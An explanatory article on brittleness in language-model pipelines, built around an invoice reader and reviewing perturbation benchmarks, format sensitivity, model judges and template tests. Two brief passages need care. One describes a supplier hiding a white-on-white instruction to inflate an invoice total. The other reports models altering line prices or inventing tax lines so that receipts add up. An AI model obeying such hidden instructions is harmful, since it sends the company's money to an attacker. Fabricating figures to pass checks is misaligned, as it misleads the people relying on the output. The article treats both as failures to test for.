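# Brittleness of language-model pipelines just outside their tested inputs, and how failure modes are mapped before use

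## What it means for a tested component to be brittle

A computer system is brittle when a small change to its input makes its output much less accurate. This has become a practical concern with language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies to requests, documents or images. A model can handle hundreds of test cases correctly and then fail on one that looks almost the same to a person.

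Businesses rarely use a language model on its own. They build a pipeline, a chain of steps in which each step's output feeds the next. Models do some of the steps, and ordinary code does the rest. Each step is a component. A language-model component consists of the model, its settings, the prompt (the instructions sent with every request), and a parser (code that turns the model's text into data for the next step).

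Builders test a component on inputs for which they can check whether the output is correct. They do this using an oracle, which may be an answer key, a rule, a person or another model. The tested distribution consists of the kinds of input in the tests and their proportions.

### An invoice reader

A company might, for example, receive its suppliers' invoices as scans and PDFs. A language model reads each page and returns the date, the currency and the total. Ordinary code checks the format of these fields and passes them to the payment system, which schedules a transfer. The builders recorded the correct values for a few hundred past invoices and adjusted the prompt until the component got nearly all of them right.

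No one looks at the individual payments, an arrangement banks call straight-through processing. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, treats a single wrongly approved amount as a critical financial error, but a correct amount sent to a human reviewer as only a small loss of time. Three slightly unusual documents then arrive.

One is a credit note, with which a supplier cancels all or part of an earlier invoice. It shows a total of −480.00. The component returns 480.00, and the company pays out money that it should have received. The correct output depends on the convention used. OpenPeppol's *Peppol International (PINT) model for Billing*, a specification for electronic invoices, allows two ways to reverse an invoice. A negative invoice flips the sign of the original amounts, while a credit note keeps the sign and only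 a document type code shows that the amounts are reversed. The component has no output field for document type, so it could copy every figure correctly from a credit note that keeps the original sign and still trigger a payment.

Another document has the date 03/04/2026, which means 3 April if the supplier is British and 4 March if it is American. Such variety is normal. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) uses Spanish electricity bills for its tests, and the same billing date can appear in them with the month in words, with slashes or with full stops.

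The last page has two totals. A specimen invoice in Lonkar's *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows how easily this happens, with a taxable subtotal of 60,750.00 rupees printed a little above a total due of 71,522.50. A builder might check that the line items and tax add up to the total, but wrong output can pass this check. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) tested models on real receipts and found that some occasionally changed the price of a line item, or made up a tax line, so that the sum came out right.

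### Brittleness, run-to-run variation, inability and attack

A wrong total can have several causes, which need different remedies. The easiest experiment is to send the same page to the component twenty times. Any differences between the answers are run-to-run variation, because the input did not change.

A language model can respond differently to the same input because it writes its output piece by piece, choosing each piece from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely candidate, so its output should be repeatable, and it mostly is. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation of the remaining differences from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which says that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and that this slightly changes the rounding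 errors. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, this matters only where two options are almost equally likely, though one reversal can change the rest of the response.

The size of the effect varies widely. In the financial tasks of *LLM Output Drift* (2025), small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave consistent outputs in 100% of runs at temperature 0, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 12.5%. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the older model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0 and in about 57% of runs with slightly altered inputs. The outputs counted as different were worded differently, but many may have been equally correct, so these figures measure instability more than error.

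Repeating a query is a poor way to find brittleness. Jin and colleagues queried two recent models five times per document and used agreement among the five answers as a sign of correctness. The AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, was between 0.54 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Their explanation is that many extraction errors are systematic. For example, a component that misreads 3 April as March 4 will tend to make the same mistake in all five answers.

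To find brittleness, a tester has to make small, deliberate changes to the input, called perturbations. A meaning-preserving perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. If a component handles the plain version correctly but fails when one line break is added, it is brittle. If it fails on every version, including the plainest, it lacks the ability, and cleaning up the input won't help.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, turned this distinction into a calculation. Let $Y$ be 1 when the answer to some version of some item is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The variance of $Y$ over all items and versions splits into two parts:

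$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance of the items' average scores, and is large when some items are reliably easy and others reliably hard. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance of scores within each item, averaged over items, and is large when answers to the same item flip between right and wrong as its surface form changes. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as a share of the total variance.

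Suppose the component is tested on three invoices in ten versions each. It gets all ten versions of the first right, none of the second, and five of the third. Accuracy is 50% and the total variance is 0.25. The item part is about 0.167 and the prompt part about 0.083, so the brittleness score is one third. If it had instead got five of the ten versions right on each invoice, accuracy would still be 50%, but the score would be 1 and the component would need quite different work.

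Romanou and colleagues note that they ran each version only once, so some of the flips may be run-to-run variation, and their figure for $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is an upper bound on the effect of the changed wording. Separating the two requires running every version several times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measure consistency across runs separately from robustness to changed conditions, and treat both as independent of raw capability. A very capable system can be less reliable than a modest one working within its limits.

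Deliberate attacks differ from these cases because someone designs the input to cause an error. A fraudulent supplier, for example, might hide an instruction to return a larger total by printing it in white on white paper. An innocent layout may expose the same underlying weakness. Past documents give some idea of how often honest suppliers use an odd date format, but not of how often an attack will occur, because an attacker can keep repeating a trick that works. Rabanser and colleagues consider only natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks.

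### What counts as slightly outside

An input can differ from the tested ones in form while containing the same information. Scanning is a common cause. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, gave five small open models clean transcripts of receipts and forms, then the text that three character-recognition programs produced from the same pages. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the best model on clean text was not the best on scanned text.

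How far a new form lies outside the tested inputs depends on the component. Gómez and Sánchez cite an older statistical classifier whose precision fell from 91.86% on familiar bill layouts to 67.20% on an unfamiliar one. In their own tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, received examples from one family of layouts and reached 95.24% precision on a visually different family. The two tests used different layouts, so they allow only a rough comparison of the methods. Layout still affected the language model, whose precision without examples ranged from 86.91% on the easiest layout to 77.67% on the hardest.

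Romanou and colleagues treat a change as affecting form alone if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed for it disappears. Replacing "3 April 2026" with "03/04/2026" meets this test only if something else on the page, such as the supplier's address, shows whether the day or the month comes first. Otherwise the tester has made the question unanswerable, and a wrong date does not show that the component is brittle.

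A change in content alters the facts, so the output should change too. In the credit note example, a component that returns the same total after a minus sign appears has failed. Ordinary accuracy measures for text recognition barely reflect this error because, as Lonkar observes, they count a lost minus sign much like a wrong letter in a paragraph of prose.

Context is everything the component receives besides the item itself. For example, a supplier may attach a payment summary to an otherwise familiar invoice. In one of Lonkar's specimens, the summary lists a gross amount of 24,780.00, a deduction of 500.00 and a net payment of 24,280.00. This adds new candidates for "the total", even though the invoice itself is unchanged. The prompt is also context. Anvari found that adding worked examples to a prompt did not steadily improve accuracy, and that the result depended heavily on which examples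 were used.

Finally, the mix of cases can change even though every single document is of a kind the builders tested.

### A test score is an average over a mix

Suppose the invoice reader is right on 99% of ordinary invoices and on 40% of credit notes. Its overall accuracy is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often each kind of document occurs.

| | Accuracy | Share of test set | Share in use |
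|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Credit notes | 40% | 1% | 15% |
| **All documents** | | **98.4% correct** | **about 90.2% correct** |

Accuracy in testing is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.9841. Accuracy in use is 0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.9015. Errors per 10,000 documents rise from 159 to 985, about six times as many, although the component has not changed. This could happen if a company took on a supplier of returnable packaging, whose customers return empty crates for credit.

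A small test set may not reveal this brittleness. For example, a set of 100 documents might contain 99 invoices and one credit note. If errors are independent, the component has about a 37% chance of getting all the invoices right and a 40% chance of getting the credit note right, so it has about a 15% chance of a perfect score.

In real scores too, which model is better can depend on the mix of documents. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two collections of business documents at the software company SAP. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of wanted values that the model found. Working from page images, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.3 on supply-chain documents and 66.4 on finance documents, while Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 75.2 and 73.3. With equal weights, Gemini 1.5 Pro averages 76.8 and Gemini 2.0 Pro averages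 74.3. If the scores are weighted by document share, which is only approximately right for F1, Gemini 1.5 Pro loses its lead once supply-chain documents make up less than about 36% of the work.

*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance over the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Neither measures performance on a company's documents if they come from a different population, as with the 15% of credit notes.

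Averaging over fields hides errors in a similar way. A component that always gets the date and currency right and gets the total right 97% of the time has 99% of its fields correct, but three payments in every hundred are wrong. Lonkar therefore proposes separate pass marks for critical fields, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset errors in amounts or signs.

### Two senses of "AI-built pipeline"

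The invoice reader is an AI-built pipeline in the sense that a model does one of the steps every time a document arrives. People also use the phrase for a pipeline whose code an AI wrote. A coding model may have written the date parser in such a pipeline months ago, and no model has to run when invoices arrive.

Both AI-written code and language models can be brittle. An AI might write a date parser and check it against five examples, all of which pass. If each example has a day above 12, such as 23/04/2026, only one reading is possible, and the tests never run the code that handles ambiguous dates. That code may well put the month first. Unlike a language model, a plain parser gives the same wrong answer to the same input on every run, and a programmer can read it and find the faulty line. Many pipelines combine the two, using AI-written code to interpret a model's output. They can then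 fail where the two meet, for instance when the model adds a sentence before its data and the parser, written to accept only data, returns nothing.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the stated range of inputs and conditions under which people intend to rely on the component. For the invoice reader, it might be typed invoices in euros or dollars, with credit notes going to a clerk. The evidence no longer applies when those conditions change materially, and whatever a new prompt or model affects needs to be tested again.

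One reproducible case is enough to show that a failure exists. Testers look for such cases with stress tests, which deliberately go outside the tested distribution, either by making small changes to tested inputs or by searching automatically for failures. A search that finds fifty invoices the component mishandles does not show how common such invoices are, because the search selects for failures.

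To find what causes an error, a tester has to compare inputs that differ in only one way. If the tester changes only the minus sign and the error appears, the sign is the trigger. To learn why the model mishandles the sign, researchers study its training data and internal workings.

Estimating how often a component fails requires counting both its failures and its opportunities to fail, on inputs that resemble those in use. The number of test inputs needed grows quickly at high reliability. Over a million invoices, 99.9% accuracy means 1,000 errors and 99.999% means 10, and an ordinary test set is far too small to distinguish these rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) contains evidence that a small subset of inputs accounts for most failures, and that models with indistinguishable benchmark scores can differ substantially in estimated failure rate.

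To learn how much harm an error does, one has to follow it beyond the component. A trial of the whole pipeline can show whether a later check catches the wrong total before the money is paid. Records of deployed systems show what happened when no check caught an error. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares and led to a legal dispute for the airline. They use such incidents to identify causes but do not compute failure rates from them, because the reports seldom include how many times the system ran without trouble.

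A failure-mode map brings these kinds of evidence together. A failure mode is a recurring error that people can describe by its trigger and effect, such as "a negative total loses its sign, and the company pays instead of collecting". For each failure mode, the map records the trigger, severity, frequency, means of detection and control. One mishandled credit note can be enough to open an entry, but estimating the frequency also requires counting the credit notes that were processed correctly.

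## Experiments that change only the wording or layout of an input

The most direct experiments on brittleness change the wording or layout of questions with known answers, without changing their meaning, and count how many answers go from right to wrong. The questions usually come from benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. Scores nearly always change, but researchers disagree about how much of the change comes from the models and how much from how the answers are graded.

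### Early experiments with prompt formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of a prompt. A prompt for a reading test might introduce the text with "Passage:" and the reply with "Answer:". Their program could put these labels in capitals, replace the colon with another separator or start a new line. For each task they calculated the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

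Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so the search program, FormatSpread, works in small batches. After each batch, it estimates a range of plausible accuracies for every format, draws one value at random from each range, and runs the next batch on the format with the highest draw. This concentrates testing on formats that look good, but formats with uncertain accuracy can still be tested. FormatSpread uses half its test runs to search for the best format and half to search for the worst.

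The best-known result is a spread of 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. Most spreads were much smaller, and the median was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a search over 320 formats. Searching more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it, so maximums from different studies are hard to compare.

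Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, varied by 18 to 29 points in three open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3%, so the worst case was unusual. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, raising one model's score by 14.2 points.

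A builder normally chooses a prompt's format once and can test it, so sensitivity to format matters most when someone later edits the prompt or replaces the model. Some researchers train models to be less sensitive to format, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews their methods. Builders have less control over the text that customers and suppliers send than over the prompt's format.

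### What Brittlebench measured

For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues altered the questions as well as the layout. Their perturbations fall into four families:

- Word-level changes add typos or stray spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "the".
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
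- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o rewrite the question with different words, a different sentence structure, or no restrictions.

They used GPT-5 to check whether the riskiest word-level changes had damaged the meaning of 2,400 questions. It found only five that had lost crucial information, for example because a split in "greater than" had obscured a comparison. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's on 94% of it. The typo program also leaves equations unchanged. However, a question can be heavily altered and still be answerable. By default, every word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo, so the typo results describe badly garbled text rather than text with a single typo.

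The team used eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC and GPQA (science), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The other two are HumanEval (writing short programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The team tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen series.

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost to the most damaging change in each family, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

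| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

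These are the worst results in each family, so a typical change does less harm. Claude lost 6.5 points when extra spaces appeared between words but only 0.2 when they appeared around punctuation. The averages are also uncertain because they cover only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level loss runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points, so the table does not establish that GPT-5 is more sensitive to such changes than Claude.

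Word-level damage affected every model by a similar amount, whatever its size. The effect of padding varied much more between models. Quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, while Claude's score rose slightly when the padding consisted of spaces or line breaks.

Paraphrasing reduced performance very little for every model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that GPT-4o writes in a standard style that other models handle easily, so paraphrases by people might reduce performance more. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), paraphrasing also had no reliable effect on the choices of four models, which answered each of 262 paraphrased prompts four times. Those prompts posed dilemmas, such as choosing between a painting and a dog when rain starts, so the test measured changes in preference, not correctness.

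Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found a much larger effect when they replaced words with synonyms. The MMLU scores of 23 models fell by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for changes to sentence structure. But they also replaced words in the answer options, and one published example turns psychology's "hierarchy of needs" into a "ladder of necessities", which might make a student who knew the theory hesitate. At least some of the drop probably comes from removing technical terms that the question depends on.

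Perturbations also changed which model looked best. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes may not be meaningful, since the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models started less than two points apart. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings most.

Real documents often have several defects at once. The team applied pairs of perturbations to Qwen3-8B on MMLU and found losses of up to about 45 points, far more than either change caused alone. The order of the two changes affected the result, and one change rarely offset the other. This case study of one small model shows that defects can compound, but not how often they do.

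### Separating hard questions from brittle answers

Simple algebra splits the total variance into an item part and a prompt part. Brittlebench's brittleness score, as in the invoice example, is the prompt part divided by the total.

Write $Y_{ij}$ for the result on version $j$ of question $i$, again 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Let $p_i$ be the average for question $i$ and $p$ the average over everything. Each result's distance from the overall average has two pieces:

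$$Y_{ij} - p = (Y_{ij} - p_i) + (p_i - p)$$

Squaring both sides produces the square of each piece and a cross term, $2(Y_{ij} - p_i)(p_i - p)$. Within a question, $p_i - p$ is constant and the distances $Y_{ij} - p_i$ add up to zero, so the cross term disappears on averaging. The average of $(Y_{ij} - p_i)^2$ within a question is $p_i(1 - p_i)$, because $Y_{ij}$ can only be 0 or 1. For $n$ questions with equal numbers of versions, this leaves

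$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - p)^2}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

A question contributes nothing to the prompt part if the model gets every version right or every version wrong. It contributes most when half the versions succeed. Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each:

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
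|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 16 answers are correct, so $p$ is 0.625 and the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. The prompt part is 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.0625, and the item part is the remaining 0.172. The prompt share is 0.0625 ÷ 0.234, or about 27%. Question D is too hard for this model, and only question C is brittle.

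In Brittlebench, the prompt share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA. Brittlebench attributes this to many models now having similar knowledge of the material, so sensitivity to form accounts for more of the remaining variation.

These shares are upper limits, because the team ran each version only once. If the model guesses on question C, with a 50% chance of success on every version, one run of each could produce the row 1, 0, 1, 0, and the formula would attribute the whole 0.0625 to the wording.

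The share also depends on which perturbations the testers choose, since harsher ones raise it. It also doesn't distinguish rewordings that improve an answer from those that make it worse. If version 1 were the original and question C had the row 0, 1, 0, 1, two of the rewordings would have improved the answer, but the share would still be 27%. A builder therefore also needs the loss from each perturbation.

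### Typos and reasoning

A natural remedy is chain-of-thought, in which the model works through the problem before it answers. Romanou and colleagues tried this with Claude on the three most harmful word-level changes, and the average loss fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Claude's accuracy rose overall, but the changes also made its written reasoning worse, as judged by GPT-5.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning throughout Brittlebench and might do better in its normal setting, though results for the newer GPT-5.4 give some reason to doubt this. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10% of the words in four benchmarks. When they replaced letters with neighbours on the keyboard, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. With 100 questions per benchmark,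 the two lower scores differ by only about 23 questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the extra reasoning clearly did not restore the lost accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues found that fillers such as "um" and "you know" did almost no harm in the four open models they tested. Swapping neighbouring letters did the most harm in mathematics, where Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 56.9% on GSM8K. The researchers link most failures on this benchmark to numbers. Their method picks characters at random, and if it can pick digits, a swap could turn 31 into 13. The question would then have a different correct answer, and a model that gave the original answer would have guessed what the writer meant. Part of the loss in mathematics may therefore not be brittleness.

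### How much of the loss comes from the marking

Many benchmarks score answers by a rigid rule. A program may look for a letter in a fixed place, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options without reading a written reply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rules cause much of the reported sensitivity to prompt changes. After a change of prompt, a model may give a correct answer in an unexpected form, which the program counts as wrong.

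In one study, researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways, with the usual rules and with a language model as judge. Under the rules, Gemma-2's score on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. In mathematics, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

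This is strong evidence about average scores, but a stable average can hide many changes in individual answers. People also marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark every time, and on GPQA only 52% did. One differing mark in 12 is enough for a question to count as inconsistent, so the chance that any particular rewording changes the mark is much lower than 27%. Still, the average stayed stable because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. That is harmless when ranking models by average score, but not when a company uses a model to process invoices, because reading one invoice correctly doesn't make up for paying another wrongly.

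The templates also changed only the instructions and left the questions free of typos. The findings are therefore compatible with Brittlebench, where paraphrasing did little harm and damaged words did more.

Brittlebench may still contain some of the same marking error, because its program accepts only an answer inside a specified tag. The chain-of-thought experiment left out questions where the program could not extract an answer. In that experiment, Claude scored 92.0% with a plain prompt before any perturbation, compared with 78.6% in the main results, and lost an average of 2.8 points from the three word-level changes, compared with 5.1. Better marking could explain the smaller loss, but so could the weighting. The experiment appears to pool all the questions, which gives more influence to large benchmarks such as MMLU, where Claude lost only about 2 points from typos.

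HumanEval tests whether a program runs and does its job, so marking cannot explain the results there. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken spacing from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the code did not run, although its logic was often sound.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) provide another test of the objection in *The Wording Effect*, because they reworded the questions and had a model judge every answer. The judge accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. Eight open models answered 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems but got every version right for only 38.2% of them.

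That worst-case figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. The rates for individual changes are easier to interpret. Across all models and benchmarks, adding whitespace broke 11.7% of previously correct answers, and rewriting a problem as a series of smaller questions broke 48.9%.

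The effect thus persists with a more flexible judge, but the exact figures should be treated with caution. Each version ran only once, and no person checked the rewordings or the marking. Using other models for rewording and marking reduced the share of problems with a newly broken answer from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%. One published example also looks doubtful. The original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, while the abridged text of the rewording asks how much thinner it is. If the full rewording also omits the figure, Phi-4 was right to reply that it had too little information.

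The study suggests that tests should include several rewordings of each problem. Of the problems where at least one rewording changed the result, one random rewording revealed 30%, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%.

In a pipeline, a reply in the wrong form can be a real failure, because the parser is part of the component. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, gives an example where the prompt asks for a diagnosis under the key "answer". After a change of vocabulary, the model still diagnosed the lung disease correctly but named the key "My answer is". A doctor would accept this reply, but a program looking for "answer" would find nothing. Hua and colleagues' distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because a better parser can handle a wrong key but can't correct a wrong diagnosis.

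### When the judge is also a model

A model judge that replaces a rigid rule may be brittle too. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the judge's instructions but kept the answers being judged the same. They tested five versions of each instruction across 12 datasets and five judge models. They measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

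Repeating the same instruction gave a kappa of 0.89, so run-to-run variation was small. With reworded instructions, kappa averaged 0.47 for rating an answer's correctness on a five-point scale. The judge models differed widely on this task, with GPT-oss-120B scoring 0.85 and Qwen3-VL scoring 0.20. Ten people given reworded instructions reached 0.80 across the tasks in their study. This measure counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, which makes the ratings look less stable than they are, but the human figure has the same drawback.

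The rewordings could also change how four models ranked. When the judge marked reading-comprehension answers for correctness, 43% of the models' rank positions changed between versions of the instruction. In one of the dialogue tests, no positions changed.

These results cast more doubt on model judges in general than on the findings of Hua and colleagues, whose judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a known correct one. People mostly agreed with its verdicts, and a different judge model gave nearly the same scores. Subasic and colleagues also found that yes-or-no verdicts were steadier than numerical ratings. The original instruction gave the same result as most of the five versions in 94.7% of yes-or-no cases, but in only 44% of cases with numerical ratings. A builder who uses a model as a judge can run several wordings of its instructions and have a person review the cases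 where the verdicts differ.

### Medical and business tasks

Most of these benchmarks resemble school exams. Damaged wording can matter less in medical texts, because they often contain the same information in several forms. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test of a small decision model on inputs with typos at a 20% rate. At most 3% of its decisions on short patient descriptions changed, compared with 28% on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The paper's explanation is that enough clinical clues survived the typos. An invoice total may appear only once, in which case a damaged digit cannot be recovered from the rest of the page.

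Kostić and colleagues also tested open-ended questions about clinical guidelines. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the scores of all but the smallest of their 23 models by no more than 2.5 points out of 50. These scores are again averages over many criteria, so a small drop could still include a serious omission in one case.

The experiment most like a business pipeline comes from the software company ServiceNow. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models four tasks based on IT support cases. Two tasks were to summarize, one was to answer questions from documents, and one was to extract values into a fixed set of fields, much as the invoice reader does. GPT-4.1 generated the cases, so they may be tidier than real ones.

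Their robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of cases in which a perturbation changes both the content of the output and its measured quality. They also sent the identical prompt twice to see how much the score falls without any perturbation. GPT-5.2 scored 93.3 on identical prompts and 90.7 after small edits to spelling, punctuation, tone and the like. It was therefore already about 7 points short of a perfect score without the edits, and about 9 points short with them. Averaged over all 11 models, the scores were 94.3 and 85.5, so for most of them the edits had a clearer effect. The score counts improvements in quality as well as losses, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy.

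Rearranging parts of the prompt did more harm than editing the text, and the average score on rearranged prompts was 76.3. The required output format could also cause sudden failures in models that otherwise did well. Ministral 3 8B, which ranked third overall, scored 92.0 when it had to produce JSON but only 58.0 with YAML, another format for the same kind of data. Gemma 3 12B produced no valid output in XML.

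## Experiments that change numbers, names or context in a familiar task

The experiments described so far change a question without changing its correct answer. Other tests keep a question's structure but change its numbers, so the answer changes too. These tests are closer to a component's everyday work. An invoice reader, for example, constantly processes familiar layouts with new amounts, but seldom the same invoice in new wording.

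### How a template produces test questions

A template is a question with blanks, a list of the values allowed in each blank, and a formula for the correct answer. In one template from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, someone places eggs on trays. There are $k$ trays that hold $x$ eggs each, and the question is how many of the $n$ eggs won't fit. A program first picks $k$, $x$ and the number left over, $r$, and then calculates the number of eggs:

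$$n = kx + r$$

With 4 trays, 6 eggs per tray and 3 eggs left over, the question mentions 27 eggs and the answer is 3. The program can also replace the eggs with olives or almonds, the trays with plates or tables, and one name with another. The ranges in this template allow 108,000 versions, and the formula gives the answer to each.

Templates suit any task where a rule determines the answer. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how to choose test versions, cites template collections for finance and engineering as well as mathematics. For the invoice reader, a program could pick line items and a tax rate, calculate the total, and print everything on a realistic invoice.

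### GSM-Symbolic

Much of this research builds on *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a set of templates from Apple. The team suspected that models had seen questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, during training, so high scores might partly reflect memory. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. Conditions on the numbers kept the answers sensible, for example by ensuring they were whole numbers. The team read ten samples per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

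They tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them, including results for versions with extra clauses.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
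| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the original questions, usually by less than ten points. Some entries in the full results are doubtful. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version are both listed at 74.6% on the altered questions, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals.

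Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers had a larger effect. Unfamiliar symbols may do more harm than unfamiliar names. In the abstract puzzles of *A2RBench* (2026), replacing familiar symbols with others lowered GPT-5's score by 17.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 4.6 points. But both models solved fewer than 40% of the symbolic puzzles overall, so the puzzles were already hard.

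### Whether the new versions are harder

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the lower scores as a sign that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. This conclusion holds only if the drop is real and the new versions are no harder than the originals, and other researchers have questioned both assumptions.

The original significance test treated each model's score on the 100 GSM8K questions as exact, but with so few questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about seven points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with that test's assumptions but concede that their results are not significant under it.

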